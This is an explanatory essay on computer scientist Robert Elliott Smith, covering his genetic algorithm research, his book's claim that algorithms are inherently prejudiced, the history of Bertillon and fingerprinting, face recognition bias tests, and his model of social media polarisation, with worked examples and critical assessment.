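# Robert Elliott Smith's Rage Inside the Machine on simplification and bias in algorithms

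## Smith's career and his research on evolutionary algorithms

Robert Elliott Smith is a computer scientist from Birmingham, Alabama, who has worked in artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1980s and is an Honorary Senior Research Fellow in computer science at University College London (UCL). He specializes in evolutionary computation, the branch of AI that borrows its methods from natural selection. Readers outside that field know him for *Rage Inside the Machine*, a book for the general public that Bloomsbury published in 2019. An algorithm is a fixed series of steps that turns inputs into a result, and Smith worries about computer programs that use algorithms to sort people, predict what they will do or recommend things to them. He argues that these programs are literally prejudiced because they reduce a person to a few measured variables and judge the person in advance from those, whether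 or not anyone intends harm.

### Career

Smith published his first papers on evolutionary methods in 1987, while he was a doctoral student in Alabama. He later became an associate professor of engineering at the University of Alabama, where he taught one of the first graduate courses on evolutionary methods. In 1997 he moved to England to direct the Intelligent Computer System Centre at the University of the West of England, a post he held until 2005. At UCL he has advised doctoral students, many in financial computing and social media research, and he was a founding member of its Centre for the Study of Decision-Making Uncertainty. He is not a professor there, although the host of The Purple Principle introduces him as one in the podcast interview *Social Media & Partisanship* (2020). The interview is Smith's fullest account of how his views changed.

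Smith has spent much of his working life in industry. His clients have included the US Navy, NASA, Boeing, Airbus and British Telecom, and he co-founded BOXARR, which makes software that models large engineering systems in a form people can read. In August 2021 Digital Catapult (2021), a British centre for technology innovation, announced that it had appointed him Head of Artificial Intelligence, in charge of its machine learning team, a start-up programme and its AI Ethics Committee. Smith, who also gives his title there as Director of AI and Data Science, has since left. The same announcement names him as a founding trustee of We and AI, a charity that works to improve AI's effects on society.

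Smith signed most of his research "Robert E. Smith", a name he shares with a neuroscientist in Melbourne. His dblp bibliography page, *Robert E. Smith 0001*, lists 19 journal articles and 40 conference papers. Nearly all the early ones concern genetic algorithms or the learning systems that grew out of them, while the later ones also cover finance, news and language. He has published elsewhere on social networks and on decisions under uncertainty.

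### Genetic algorithms and the problem of lost genes

A genetic algorithm is a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and breeds new ones from the better ones. In the knapsack problem, for example, the goal is to choose which objects to put in a bag so that their total value is as high as possible without exceeding a weight limit. Each candidate is a string of 0s and 1s, one digit per object, where 1 means "pack it". Zwanepol Klinkmeijer (2006), in *A Serial Population Algorithm for Dynamic Optimization Problems*, describes the usual cycle. The program fills the first population with random strings and gives each a fitness score. It then selects parents, with higher-scoring strings more likely to be chosen. It makes children by crossover, which joins part of one parent's string to part of the other's, and then by mutation, which flips an occasional digit. The children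 form the next generation, and the cycle repeats.

This kind of selection makes the strings more and more alike. That does little harm if the problem stays the same and the population has settled on the right answer. If the problem changes, the population may have lost the digits needed for the new answer.

In a population of ten strings, five have a 1 in the digit for one heavy object and five have a 0. The weight limit is low enough that any string that packs the object breaks it, and strings that break the limit leave no children. After one generation, all ten strings have a 0. Now the limit rises, and the best load includes the heavy object. Crossover cannot bring back the 1 because it only reshuffles digits that some parent already has. Mutation can restore it, but at a typical rate of one flip per thousand digits, the chance that a 1 turns up among ten strings is about 1 percent per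 generation. On average, this will take about a hundred generations, and if the limit drops again before then, no string will have carried the better load while it was allowed.

Most plants and animals are diploid, meaning they carry their genes in pairs, and one member of a pair (the dominant gene) can mask the other (the recessive one). Suppose each of the ten candidates has two digits for the heavy object, and 0 dominates 1. A candidate with one of each behaves like a candidate with two 0s, so selection cannot remove its hidden 1. Only a candidate with two 1s packs the object and dies. If *q* is the share of 1s, parents pair at random and the population is large, then a share *q*² of the children die, and the share of 1s among the survivors is (*q* − *q*²)/(1 − *q*²), which simplifies to *q*/(1 + *q*). After *n* generations it is *q*/(1 + *nq*). Starting from one half, the recessive 1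 still makes up a tenth of the genes after eight generations, whereas the population with single genes lost it after one. When the limit rises, each new child has a 1 in 100 chance of inheriting two 1s. With ten children, the chance of recovering the heavy object is roughly 10 percent per generation, compared with 1 percent from mutation alone. In a population as small as ten, chance will sometimes eliminate the last copies anyway.

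Smith's first well-known result tested this idea. Goldberg and Smith (1987), in *Nonstationary function optimization using genetic algorithm with dominance and diploidy*, used a 17-object knapsack problem that switched back and forth between two conditions. (David Goldberg later wrote what Zwanepol Klinkmeijer calls the first real textbook on genetic algorithms.) They compared an ordinary algorithm with single genes, a version with paired genes and a fixed rule of dominance, and a version with paired genes whose dominance could itself evolve. The third version used three gene values: a 0, a recessive 1 that yields to the 0, and a dominant 1 that overrides it. It adapted to the sudden switches faster than the other two. A fixed rule lets only the recessive digit be carried without being expressed, but usually some objects belong in the best load only under the first condition and others only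 under the second. With three values, a 0 can be carried unexpressed behind a dominant 1 during one phase, and a recessive 1 behind a 0 during the other.

Smith and Goldberg published a fuller analysis, *Diploidy and Dominance in Artificial Genetic Search*, in 1992. They showed that hidden recessives keep a population varied without the disruption of a high mutation rate. They also found that the stock of recessives depends on past conditions, so it acts as a rough, probabilistic memory of recurring situations.

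Later work narrowed the claim. In *A Comparison of Dominance Mechanisms and Simple Mutation on Non-stationary Problems* (1998), Lewis, Hart and Ritchie used a 14-object knapsack problem whose target weight alternated between 12,643 and 2,837 every 1,500 generations. They ran each method 50 times with a population of 150. Paired genes alone gave no significant advantage over single genes, but they helped when the program also switched dominance in any candidate whose fitness had dropped by a fifth. Single genes did about as well when the program responded to the same drop with a burst of mutation. Over the first ten phases of the 50 runs, the mutation method found the perfect load 400 times out of 500, and the better of the two dominance-switching methods found it 398 times. The other dominance method, which in effect stored two answers, succeeded 297 times and did poorly when the targets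 were random instead of alternating.

None of this overturns the 1987 result. Lewis and colleagues did not test Goldberg and Smith's three-value scheme, and they agree that dominance has to be able to change. But their experiments show that stored variety is one remedy among several, and that memory helps only when earlier conditions return. The size of the problem may also matter. In *Diploidy in evolutionary algorithms for dynamic optimization problems*, Shabash and Wiese (2015) found that their version with paired genes relocated the best solution faster than single genes as the space of possible solutions grew.

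### Populations that work as a team

Smith spent much of the 1990s on programs in which the whole population is the answer, rather than a single string as in the knapsack problem. The main example is the learning classifier system, which Monash University's *Learning Classifiers* (2013) credits to John Holland, the American scientist who also devised genetic algorithms. It learns a set of if-then rules. At each step the program encodes its situation as a string of digits and picks out the rules whose "if" part fits. These compete, and the winning rule determines the action. If a reward follows, the program raises its rating of that rule. From time to time a genetic algorithm breeds new rules from well-rated ones and discards poor ones. The basis for the ratings has changed over the years. According to Bull (2014), in *From CS-1 to XCS*, modern systems follow Stewart Wilson's XCS, which rates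 a rule by how accurately it predicts the reward and usually breeds rules only with others that apply in the same situation.

Such a system needs different rules for different situations, so a genetic algorithm's tendency to fill the population with copies of one winner would ruin it. *Using Genetic Algorithms to Explore Pattern Recognition in the Immune System* (Forrest, Javornik and colleagues, 1993), which Smith wrote with three co-authors, studies how to prevent that. Its model represents both antigens (foreign molecules that the immune system must recognise) and antibodies as strings of 64 binary digits. An antibody scores one point for each digit that differs from the antigen's digit in the same position. In each round, the program draws one antigen and a sample of antibodies at random, and credits only the best match. It typically runs three rounds per antibody before it breeds the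 next generation.

In the simplest experiment there were 100 antibodies and two antigens, one all 0s and the other all 1s. No single antibody can match both. The researchers started with 99 antibodies of one type and 1 of the other, and in fewer than ten generations the population returned to an even split. This happened because the rare type wins more often. With 300 rounds per generation and 30 antibodies sampled in each round, the lone antibody is in the sample 30 percent of the time and faces the antigen it matches half the time, so it wins roughly 45 rounds. The other 99 share about 150 wins against the antigen they match, or about 1.5 each. The lone antibody therefore gets about thirty times as many wins as each of the others, and this advantage shrinks as its type multiplies.

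The model needed about 15 antibodies per antigen to maintain this balance, and a population of 200 could cover 11 different antigens but not 12. Sample size also mattered. Samples of 30 had worked, but with samples of 5 the antibodies converged on a single type. In another experiment, with three antigens that a compromise antibody could partly match, samples of 2 or 3 produced only the compromise, while samples of 7 or more produced specialists for each antigen. In a companion analysis, Forrest, Perelson and Smith traced the cooperation to the matching procedure, which has much the same effect as explicitly penalising candidates for resembling one another.

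The best-known application was to air combat. Through the 1990s Smith and Bruce Dike, later with three other colleagues, used classifier systems to discover manoeuvres for fighter aircraft in simulation. A rule might tell the aircraft to turn hard if an opponent is close behind (an invented example). *Two-Sided, Genetics-Based Learning to Discover Novel Fighter Combat Maneuvers*, which dblp dates to 2001, describes a system in which both aircraft learn. Each side faces an opponent that keeps adapting, so a winning manoeuvre may stop working. This is a harder form of the changing-environment problem of 1987. The technique could produce tactics that nobody had written into it, in a simulator and under a scoring rule that the engineers chose.

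### From search algorithms to societies

These experiments support the conclusion that a varied population recovers better when conditions change, provided that either old conditions tend to return or several different tasks need doing at once, and that the scoring somehow protects the minority. Smith draws a much broader lesson. He told The Purple Principle that "diversity is the fuel of innovation and the fuel of robustness", and that communities in which everyone believes the same story become dangerously inflexible. He supports this by comparison with aircraft, which often carry mechanical, electrical and hydraulic systems that back one another up, because a fault that the designers overlooked in one is unlikely to recur in another. He thinks politics should mix its strategies for the same reason.

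This is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses about people, but it is weak evidence about them. The programs have a fitness score, and there is no agreed score for opinions or ways of life. People can also change their minds and look up what earlier generations knew, which bit strings cannot do. Applied to societies, the result from Lewis and colleagues would point the other way, since a nearly uniform population that experimented heavily after a shock did as well as one that already had variety.

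The immune model counts as a success when half its strings are all 0s and half are all 1s. These two groups are as far apart as the model allows, and their mixed offspring are mostly useless. Smith insists that he does not want this for a society. In the interview he distinguishes diversity from polarisation, the division of a population into camps that lie far apart, and complains that American news channels offer different voices to audiences that never mix. The antibody experiments therefore did not measure the kind of diversity he recommends for people, in which different groups are in contact. Studies of human beings would be needed to show whether such contact makes a society more tolerant or more robust.

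Smith supports that point with a memory from his own childhood. He grew up in Alabama in the 1960s, and when the authorities began busing children between neighbourhoods to desegregate the schools, he was afraid of his new black classmates. He says that getting to know them had a very positive effect on his life, which he had not expected, and he gives this as a reason to want media that mix their audiences. The memory is one man's experience, but it explains his conviction better than his research on genetic algorithms does.

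### A change of mind about technology

Smith says his view of his own work was first challenged on a blind date in 1987. He had taken a woman from New York to a bar in Birmingham and was describing his research on artificial intelligence when a stranger at the table, who had been listening, said "Heil Hitler, pal!" The evening ended early. In the car, she told him she thought he was morally confused about what he was doing. He says he set the episode aside until he wrote the book.

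At the time, he says, he held what he takes to be the common opinion, that "technology doesn't have morals; only its users do". He now calls that position "slightly irresponsible" where AI is concerned, because AI continues a long practice of quantifying and simplifying people that in his view has never been far from bigotry. By this reasoning, choosing which few variables will represent a person is already a moral decision, made before anyone uses the program. The argument applies to only part of his career, since a genetic algorithm that represents the contents of a knapsack as a string wrongs nobody by leaving things out.

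Smith says he changed his mind long after the bar in Birmingham. He attributes the change to recent elections, above all the American one of 2016, and to the number of people who by then were getting their news from feeds arranged by algorithms. He still thinks AI is useful and powerful, but he objects that people are using it incautiously.

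## The argument that algorithms are prejudiced, and the history behind it

Smith bases his claim that algorithms are prejudiced on the meaning of the word "prejudiced". He told The Purple Principle that when a shop recommends a purchase or a dating site recommends a partner, the program works by "reducing people to a tractable number of variables", meaning variables few and simple enough for a computer to handle, and computing with those. To be prejudiced, he says, is to prejudge, and prejudging a person requires simplifying and generalising. A program that sorts people does both, so he concludes that it is prejudiced.

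In *Rage Inside The Machine*, his 2019 Talks at Google lecture on the book, Smith asked whether the problem goes beyond "programmer or data prejudice" to something inherent in the technology. This is a stronger claim than the usual complaint about biased data, because if it is true, better data would not fully solve the problem.

### The argument in numbers

Suppose a lender wants at least an 80 percent chance of repayment and knows only which of two groups an applicant belongs to. Out of every 100 people, 90 would repay in group A and 70 in group B. The lender accepts everyone in A and refuses everyone in B, including the 70 who would have repaid. Most people would call that prejudice even if they weren't using Smith's definition.

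Now the lender also asks whether each applicant has a steady job.

| Group | Steady job | People | Would repay | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| A | No | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| B | Yes | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| B | No | 40 | 16 | 40% |

If the lender uses the new question only for group B, it makes 160 loans instead of 100 and wrongly refuses 16 people instead of 70. Borrowers repay 90 percent of the loans in both cases.

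If the lender uses the question for both groups, everyone with a steady job clears the 80 percent bar and no one else does. The lender could then delete the group column without changing any decision. But it still refuses 40 percent of B and 20 percent of A. Among people who would have repaid, it refuses 16 of 70 in B (23 percent) and 14 of 90 in A (16 percent). With the extra variable, the lender no longer judges people by group, but there is still algorithmic bias in the sense of unequal results. Whether those results are unjust depends partly on why fewer people in B have steady jobs, which the table doesn't show.

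The lender still refuses thirty people a loan because of what others like them tend to do. Using more variables might reduce that number, but it would reach zero only if the lender could predict everyone perfectly. Smith is therefore right that any realistic prediction involves some prejudging. But so does the judgement of a bank manager who goes by a handshake, or a doctor who goes by a patient's age. If every generalisation counts as prejudice, we can no longer use the word to distinguish a lender who wrongly refuses 70 people from one who wrongly refuses 16, a difference that matters a great deal to the 54 people whom only the first would refuse.

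UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Robert Elliott Smith*, the listing for a talk he gave in Australia, quotes him as saying "I'm not just an algorithm and neither are you." Few lenders would disagree, but they need only a good estimate of one thing about an applicant. Leaving out the rest does harm when it makes that estimate worse or when the lender is estimating the wrong thing.

### Large models and crude categories

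The phrase "a small number of variables" describes a credit score better than a large language model, which computes with billions of adjustable numbers and can read an applicant's whole CV. Smith grants that AI is complex in scale and speed, but maintains that "at its root, it's highly simplifying". One way to test this is to check whether a model given plenty of information about a person still judges them by category.

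In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had leading models screen CVs for interviews and varied the candidates' apparent race and sex. When the prompt included realistic details about the employer, interview rates for otherwise similar candidates differed by up to 12 percent. The models could also infer race from clues such as the candidate's college, and nothing in their written reasoning indicated that race had mattered. Karvonen and Marks then found the patterns of internal activity that tracked race and sex and neutralised them. This reduced the gap to below 2.5 percent in every case, and usually below 1 percent.

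This is good evidence for part of Smith's view. The models had formed something much like a racial category, and it changed their decisions even though they had a whole CV to judge by. But the bias favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men, which is not what we would expect if Victorian prejudice had survived in the models. Since the repair left the models otherwise about as capable as before, the bias was not an unavoidable result of simplifying.

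Language models also reproduce older stereotypes. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues tested eight models whose developers had trained them to avoid open prejudice. When asked to match words with names typical of different groups, the models tended to follow stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They most likely learned these from human writing, so the result fits the usual explanation, biased data, at least as well as it fits Smith's.

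### From the bell curve to eugenics

Smith looks for the origins of this prejudice well before computers. According to Magdy's (2022) review in Genetic Programming and Evolvable Machines, *Robert Elliott Smith*, the book's history starts with al-Khwarizmi, the mathematician whose Latinised name gave us the word "algorithm". It then covers the bell curve, Darwin's theory of evolution, Adam Smith's economics and Noam Chomsky's linguistics.

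The bell curve is the clearest example of simplification. Many human measurements, such as the heights of adult men, cluster around an average and become rarer at the same rate on both sides. Two numbers, the average and the spread, can then summarise a million men, and a man's own height is enough to rank him among them. IQ tests apply the same idea to the mind by converting a person's answers into a position on such a curve. Magdy reports that Smith sees the same simplification in AI programs, which represent a task as separate features that he calls "atoms". Adam Smith and Chomsky are presumably part of this history because each used fairly simple rules to explain something complicated, a market or a language.

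The history moves from Darwin to his cousin Francis Galton, who coined the term eugenics for improving the human stock by selective breeding. Doctorow (2019), in a Boing Boing review also titled *Rage Inside the Machine*, says the book connects AI with eugenics, neoliberal economics and far-right populism. According to Doctorow, Smith thinks the rise of evolutionary algorithms has revived the idea that society must protect its "best" members, although Smith's own research on diversity points the other way. Smith also discussed the eugenic background of algorithmic bias on the Science Focus podcast.

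Galton, the founder of eugenics, did supply one of the basic tools of statistical prediction. Barnes, in *History*, a chapter on the development of fingerprinting, describes the laboratory where Galton measured visitors in seventeen ways in the 1880s. Galton noticed that forearm length varied with height, and from this he derived the first correlation coefficient, a number for how closely two quantities vary together. A program that predicts repayment from employment depends on relationships of this kind.

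### Bertillon, Lombroso and the two Wests

In *Face recognition tech is everywhere but it has prejudices it won't admit*, an article for the Big Issue, Smith applies this history to the police. He begins with two of Galton's contemporaries. Alphonse Bertillon, a clerk with the Paris police, introduced a system in 1882 that identified offenders by their bodily measurements. Barnes explains that there were eleven, including height, head width and the length of the left little finger. Cesare Lombroso, an Italian criminologist, claimed that measurements of the face could reveal a person's criminal potential. Smith argues that modern algorithms depend on "simplified metrics, not unlike those" of both men, and that a mass of mathematics now hides the simplification.

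Lombroso wanted to know what kind of person he was looking at, and his answer was a prejudgement. Bertillon, however, wanted to identify the individual. His measurements implied nothing about character and were useful only so far as they distinguished one person from another.

Lombroso's project has had modern imitators. Scientific American reported on Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who trained a program on 1,856 photographs and claimed it could tell from facial features whether someone was a convicted criminal. The magazine retold an old (and apocryphal) computer science story about a program that seemed to distinguish Russian tanks from American ones but had only learned that the Russian photographs were blurry. Wu and Zhang's program may have made a similar mistake, because their pictures of convicts came from the police and the others from the internet.

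Smith offers a single case against Bertillon, that of Will West, a black man who arrived in 1903 at the penitentiary in Leavenworth, Kansas, which already held another black man with the same name and measurements. Smith calls such errors "inevitable since the Bertillon measures reflected the racial biases of the era", and says they led to fingerprints replacing the system.

Historians of identification dispute this story. The two men existed, and their looks and measurements were very close, but Olsen (1987), in *A Fingerprint Fable*, found that the dramatic comparison of their fingerprints probably never took place. The prison's records clerk measured Will West in May 1903. The warden did not ask permission to use fingerprints until September 1904, and the clerk took the two men's prints in October 1905. The story was first published in 1918. The clerk wrote two articles on identification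 and did not mention the story in either. Yet KCUR (2015), a Kansas City radio station, quoted a local historian who still credited the two Wests with starting the search for a better system.

The adoption of fingerprinting did not depend on the Wests either. British India made it the sole method of identifying prisoners in 1897, after two officials reported that it was simpler, cheaper, quicker and more certain than measuring bodies. Smith also says that Galton inspired Bertillon. On fingerprints, at least, Bertillon influenced Galton, since Pearson, in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, quotes Galton as saying that he became interested in them in 1888 while preparing a lecture on Bertillon's method.

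There are better explanations for the matching measurements than racial bias. The men were probably related. Barnes notes that they wrote to the same family members and that a fellow inmate said they were twins. The match was also imperfect, according to Dickinson College's *Fingerprints*, which draws on the historian Simon Cole. Their feet differed in length by 7 millimetres, far more than Bertillon's rules allowed, and officials glossed over the difference.

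In 1888 Galton spotted a weakness in the method itself. Its admirers calculated as if the measurements were independent, although tall people usually have long arms and long feet. Suppose each of the eleven measurements is equally likely to be small, medium or large. If they were independent, there would be 3¹¹, or 177,147, equally common combinations. A prison with 1,000 inmates contains 499,500 pairs, so about three pairs would share a combination by chance. If the measurements overlap so much that the eleven are worth only seven independent ones, there are just 2,187 combinations, and about 228 pairs would be expected to match. The exact figures in millimetres would separate most of them, but a careless clerk could still confuse a few, even if all the inmates were of the same race.

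The Wests' case therefore shows that a small set of overlapping measurements can fail to tell two people apart. To show racial bias, one would have to find that the system confused unrelated black prisoners more often than unrelated white ones. Racism appears instead in the history of fingerprinting. Dickinson College argues that campaigners for fingerprinting exploited the belief that black men all look alike, and adds that American police in the 1920s sorted their fingerprint cards into "white", "yellow" and "black". The police added these labels even though the ridges on a finger don't indicate race.

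### Tests of face recognition

Official testers have made the comparison for face recognition that is missing in the West case. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Patrick Grother and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined 189 algorithms from 99 developers. They counted false positives, cases where a program wrongly matches photographs of two different people. Many algorithms made this mistake more often with Asian and African American faces than with white ones, often by a factor of 10 to 100. However, some algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces.

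Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the program that police use to search custody photographs, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. When the match threshold was set low, searches for people not in the database wrongly produced a candidate 0.04 percent of the time for white subjects, 4.0 percent for Asian subjects and 5.5 percent for black subjects. The rate was 9.9 percent for black women and 0.4 percent for black men.

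Smith was right that face recognition can treat races very unequally, but these tests give less support to his explanation. All the programs simplify, typically by turning a face into a list of a few hundred numbers, yet the gaps between races vary widely from program to program. The Chinese exception suggests that much depends on whose faces the developers used for training. The Big Issue article also lists "biases in the data" as a cause, along with flaws in design.

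His explanation works better in a modified form. Training a program mostly on white faces will produce a list of numbers that captures well how white faces differ from one another, but may capture much less of how black faces differ. The program simplifies every face in the same way, but the result is coarser for some people than for others, as it was for group B when the lender knew nothing about jobs.

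### What a method's origin can prove

Even where Smith has the history right, it cannot show that a method is biased today. Correlation began with Galton, a eugenicist, and auditors now use it to detect discrimination. Galton himself looked for a link between fingerprints and character and, Barnes reports, concluded there was none. Finding out whether a program treats people unfairly requires testing the program.

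Smith could reasonably reply that a test of accuracy only compares a program's answers with something the testers accept as correct. If an employer trains a program to predict IQ scores and it predicts them perfectly, it will pass, even if nobody has asked whether one number is a sensible measure of ability. Somebody made that decision over a century ago, and the employer has inherited it. Similarly, a program that predicts convictions learns partly whom the police arrest and the courts convict, however accurate it may be. Smith complains in the book that people learn the mathematics of AI as if it were free of context, whereas students of art or music learn where their subject came from. History is useful here because it can reveal a choice that later users no longer notice they are making. It bears much more on what a program is built to predict than on the arithmetic it uses.

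### Reception

Magdy and Doctorow both reviewed the book favorably, and neither disputes its history or its claim that algorithms are prejudiced. Magdy had expected a technical book and was surprised that it mixed mathematics with politics, art and memoir. He thought non-experts would find about 80 percent of it easy, and he agreed with Smith about the danger of reducing intelligence to measurable features. Doctorow called the book a "vital addition" to the debate on algorithmic decisions.

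The endorsements are a weaker guide. The bookseller Green Bean Books includes nine in its listing for *Rage Inside the Machine*, one of them from David Goldberg, Smith's co-author on the 1987 knapsack experiments. Two others are credited separately to Doctorow and Boing Boing, but the Boing Boing quotation comes from Doctorow's review, so the nine endorsements represent eight people.

According to the bookseller Readings, *Rage Inside the Machine* was shortlisted for the 2020 Business Book Awards, where it competed in the specialist category. The Bookseller counted 73 shortlisted titles across 11 categories that year. The specialist prize went to Jono Bacon's *People Powered*, about how businesses can build communities.

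## Social media and polarisation: Smith's model and the field experiments

Smith blames social media for much of the hostility in recent politics. According to the programme page for the BBC's *Can an algorithm be racist?* (2019), a radio documentary in which he explained his book, he thinks algorithms have created divisions and "turned many of us into bigots". Rising Up With Sonali (2019), an American interview show, introduced him as someone who thinks the platforms' algorithms are the problem.

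Smith gave a fuller account to The Purple Principle in 2020. He said platforms sort people into categories, including political ones, largely for the benefit of advertisers. The same sorting then shapes the news each person gets, which he calls "the worst kind of narrowcasting" because it also aggravates people's emotions. Users often like or share a story after reading only its headline. These are yes-or-no operations, so he thinks people end up "behaving like algorithms". Once a population is divided, others can exploit the division. His example is Cambridge Analytica, the British firm that used the Facebook data of tens of millions of Americans to help Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. When the host asked how much of the harm came from the technology and how much from people manipulating it, Smith said it was "really hard to say" and described feedback loops between the two.

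Smith told the programme he believed that half of Americans got their news entirely from Facebook during the 2016 election. That figure is almost certainly too high, because *The Facebook filter bubble* (American Economic Association, 2021) reports that 52 percent of Americans got at least some of their news there in 2019.

The rest of Smith's account depends on two causal claims. The first is that the ranking algorithm, which decides what posts a user sees and in what order, narrows what people see. The second is that this narrowing drives them apart. Smith has researched the second claim.

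### A network with a biased minority

In *A minimalistic model of bias, polarization and misinformation in social networks*, Sikder, Smith and colleagues (2020) simulated social network users trying to find out whether a statement such as "global warming is happening" is true. In the model it is true. Each user has the same number of contacts, *k*, and starts with one piece of news, called a signal, which is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. At each step, users send every signal they have collected to all their contacts. A user's signal mix, *x*, is the share of their signals that support the statement, and the user believes the statement if *x* is above one half. Users treat repeated copies of a signal as independent evidence.

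For an unbiased user, this amounts to averaging. The new mix is

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = [*x*ᵢ(*t*) + the sum of the contacts' mixes at time *t*] / (*k* + 1).

If everyone follows this rule, all the mixes converge on the initial share of true signals. If that share was 55 percent, everyone ends up with a mix of 0.55 and believes the truth.

In the model, a fraction *f* of users are biased. When a signal contradicts what a biased user believes, the user rejects it with probability *q*, replaces it with an agreeable one and passes that on. If *q* is 0.6 and a biased user who disbelieves a claim receives ten signals supporting it, the user keeps about four and replaces about six with opposing ones. Biased users can still change their minds if enough contrary signals get through.

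This minority eventually determines what everyone else thinks. Let *Y* be the share of biased users who believe the statement once they have stopped switching sides. The unbiased users' average mix settles at *Y*, whatever the original news was. The biased believers settle at (1 − *q*)*Y* + *q* and the biased disbelievers at (1 − *q*)*Y*.

Both camps survive only if the believers' mix stays above one half and the disbelievers' mix stays below it, which requires

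(1 − 2*q*) / (2(1 − *q*)) ≤ *Y* ≤ 1 / (2(1 − *q*)).

The published paper swaps these two limits in the lines that describe consensus, but the limits given here follow from its equation for the long-run mixes. When *q* is above one half, the condition always holds. When *q* is 0.2, *Y* has to lie between 0.375 and 0.625. If 65 percent of the biased users start out as believers, the disbelievers' mix moves towards 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52, so they begin to convert, and each conversion makes the next more likely until everyone believes. If only 35 percent start out as believers, the same process eliminates the truth. Mild bias is riskier than strong bias in one respect, because it lets one side eliminate the other.

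Where both camps survive, the unbiased users do not all end up with the same mix. Their mixes scatter around the average *x* with a variance of approximately

σ² ≈ *f q*² *x*(1 − *x*) / *k*.

This is the paper's main formula for lasting polarisation. More biased users or stronger bias widen the scatter, and more contacts narrow it. The formula does not include the size of the network, so the division persists however many people join.

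Suppose a network has 1,000 users with six contacts each, and 400 of the users are biased with *q* = 0.6. Of the biased users, 220 believe the statement and 180 do not, so *Y* and the average mix are both 0.55. The variance is 0.4 × 0.36 × 0.2475 / 6, or about 0.0059, which gives a standard deviation of 0.077. On a bell curve with that average and spread, 26 percent of the area lies below one half. About 155 of the 600 unbiased users therefore end up believing something false, though they never rejected any evidence, and none would without the biased users.

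| Network | Unbiased users who end up wrong |
|---|---|
| As described | 26% |
| 24 contacts each instead of 6 | 10% |
| 60 unbiased users become biased, 30 on each side | 30% |
| 60 unbiased users become biased, all on the true side | 9% |

A very small biased minority creates a different danger, because its few members may start with bad information. Suppose each signal is right 53 percent of the time. In a network of 1,000 unbiased users, the average mix of signals has about a 3 percent chance of favouring the wrong answer. If 50 of the users are strongly biased, the result depends on those 50 users' starting signals, and the chance rises to about a third. This is why Sikder and colleagues find that, among networks with some biased users, accuracy is highest at an intermediate number, though a network with none is more accurate still.

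### A model without a ranking algorithm

In this model, everyone sends everything to every contact, and no program ranks or selects posts. Sikder and colleagues suggest that *q* could represent people ignoring or twisting unwelcome news themselves, or personalised news algorithms filtering it out for them. The equations are the same either way, so the model cannot show which is happening or how much a platform adds to what people would do without it.

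Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019) modelled the algorithm explicitly in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*. They started from a standard model in which people meet at random and those with fairly similar opinions move closer in their views. When they added platforms' tendency to select content close to a user's own position, polarisation increased. Their model is closer to Smith's public claim than his own is, but it is also a simulation.

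Smith's model supports one important part of his story, that selective filtering by or for a minority can keep a whole population divided, including people who would accept any evidence. It does not cover advertising categories or likes. It also measures polarisation as the share of users who hold the less common belief, so two people with mixes of 0.49 and 0.51 count as being on opposite sides. The bigotry in his book's subtitle is a matter of how people feel about one another, which the model does not simulate.

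### Broadband and belief in global warming

Sikder and colleagues compared the model with data from about 2,930 American counties. The preprint, *When facts fail* (2018), describes the test most fully. They used Yale survey estimates of the share of each county's residents who thought global warming was happening and the share who regularly discussed it with friends and family, taking discussion as a measure of *k*. After controlling for discussion, they used government figures on home broadband as a measure of *f*, on the theory that the internet makes it easier to avoid unwelcome news.

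Counties with more broadband had slightly more believers in global warming, with a coefficient of +1.55, but this became −2.40 after the researchers controlled for discussion. The likely objection is that believers talk about global warming more, so discussion may be a result of belief. To address this, the researchers used an index of community life, covering things like congregations and public meetings, to isolate differences in discussion that belief had not caused. The direct effect of broadband was then −1.71, but broadband also went with more discussion, which added 2.74, for a net effect of +1.03. By their own estimate, then, the internet helped people learn the truth on this issue overall.

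The effect is also smaller than the preprint suggests. The preprint describes these numbers as the effect of one extra percentage point of access, but its standard errors only make sense if access is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In that case, −1.71 is the difference, in percentage points of belief, between a county with no broadband and one where every home has it.

The test's weakest point is its handling of politics. Republicans are less likely than other Americans to believe in global warming. Adding the 2016 vote to the equation explained more of the variation, but the researchers left it out of the final version. They checked that their index of community life had only a weak correlation (0.14) with the Republican vote. But a congregation might influence its members' views on climate by means other than conversation. The negative coefficient also combines every other effect of being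 online, from Facebook's ranking to a reader's choice of news site. The researchers call the test "merely an initial exploration".

They also suggest that the model can reconcile three earlier studies, which found respectively that internet use increased polarisation, reduced it and made no difference. For instance, they point out that older Americans, among whom polarisation has grown most and who use the internet least, also have fewer contacts. This may be right, but a model that fits all three results gets little support from any of them unless someone measures bias and connections separately in each case.

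### Debunking and unblocking

The published paper's abstract lists the downsides of debunking among its topics, but the argument appears only in the preprint. There, Sikder and colleagues treat debunking as an arms race in which each side refutes the other's claims and so adds to the number of biased users. Accuracy improves at first and then declines. They would rather connect unbiased users with one another or, better still, remove false stories from the news that enters the network, though they admit that deciding which stories are false is difficult.

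The conclusion depends on the other side fighting back equally hard. In the worked example, 30 recruits for each side raise the share of unbiased users who are wrong from 26 to 30 percent, but 60 recruits for the true side alone cut it to 9 percent. The model gives no reason to expect either response, so it is a weak argument against fact-checking.

Smith's advice to users draws on the same work. He told The Purple Principle that people should try to unblock those they had blocked merely for disagreeing with them, though not trolls or people who are "dangerously offensive". He said "our studies have definitely shown" that opening up connections lets information reach users and flow through them to others.

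In the model, more contacts reduce polarisation, from 26 to 10 percent in the example. But that assumes everyone in the network goes from 6 contacts to 24, with the same proportion of biased users among them. Someone who unblocks an angry uncle adds a single contact, quite possibly a biased one, whereas the preprint recommends more links between unbiased people so that information can bypass the biased ones. More contacts also help only if most of the biased users believe the truth. If 45 percent of them did instead of 55 percent, going from 6 contacts to 24 would reduce the share of unbiased users who are right from 26 to 10 percent. The simulated users also never become angrier when they hear from an opponent, which is presumably what worries most people about unblocking.

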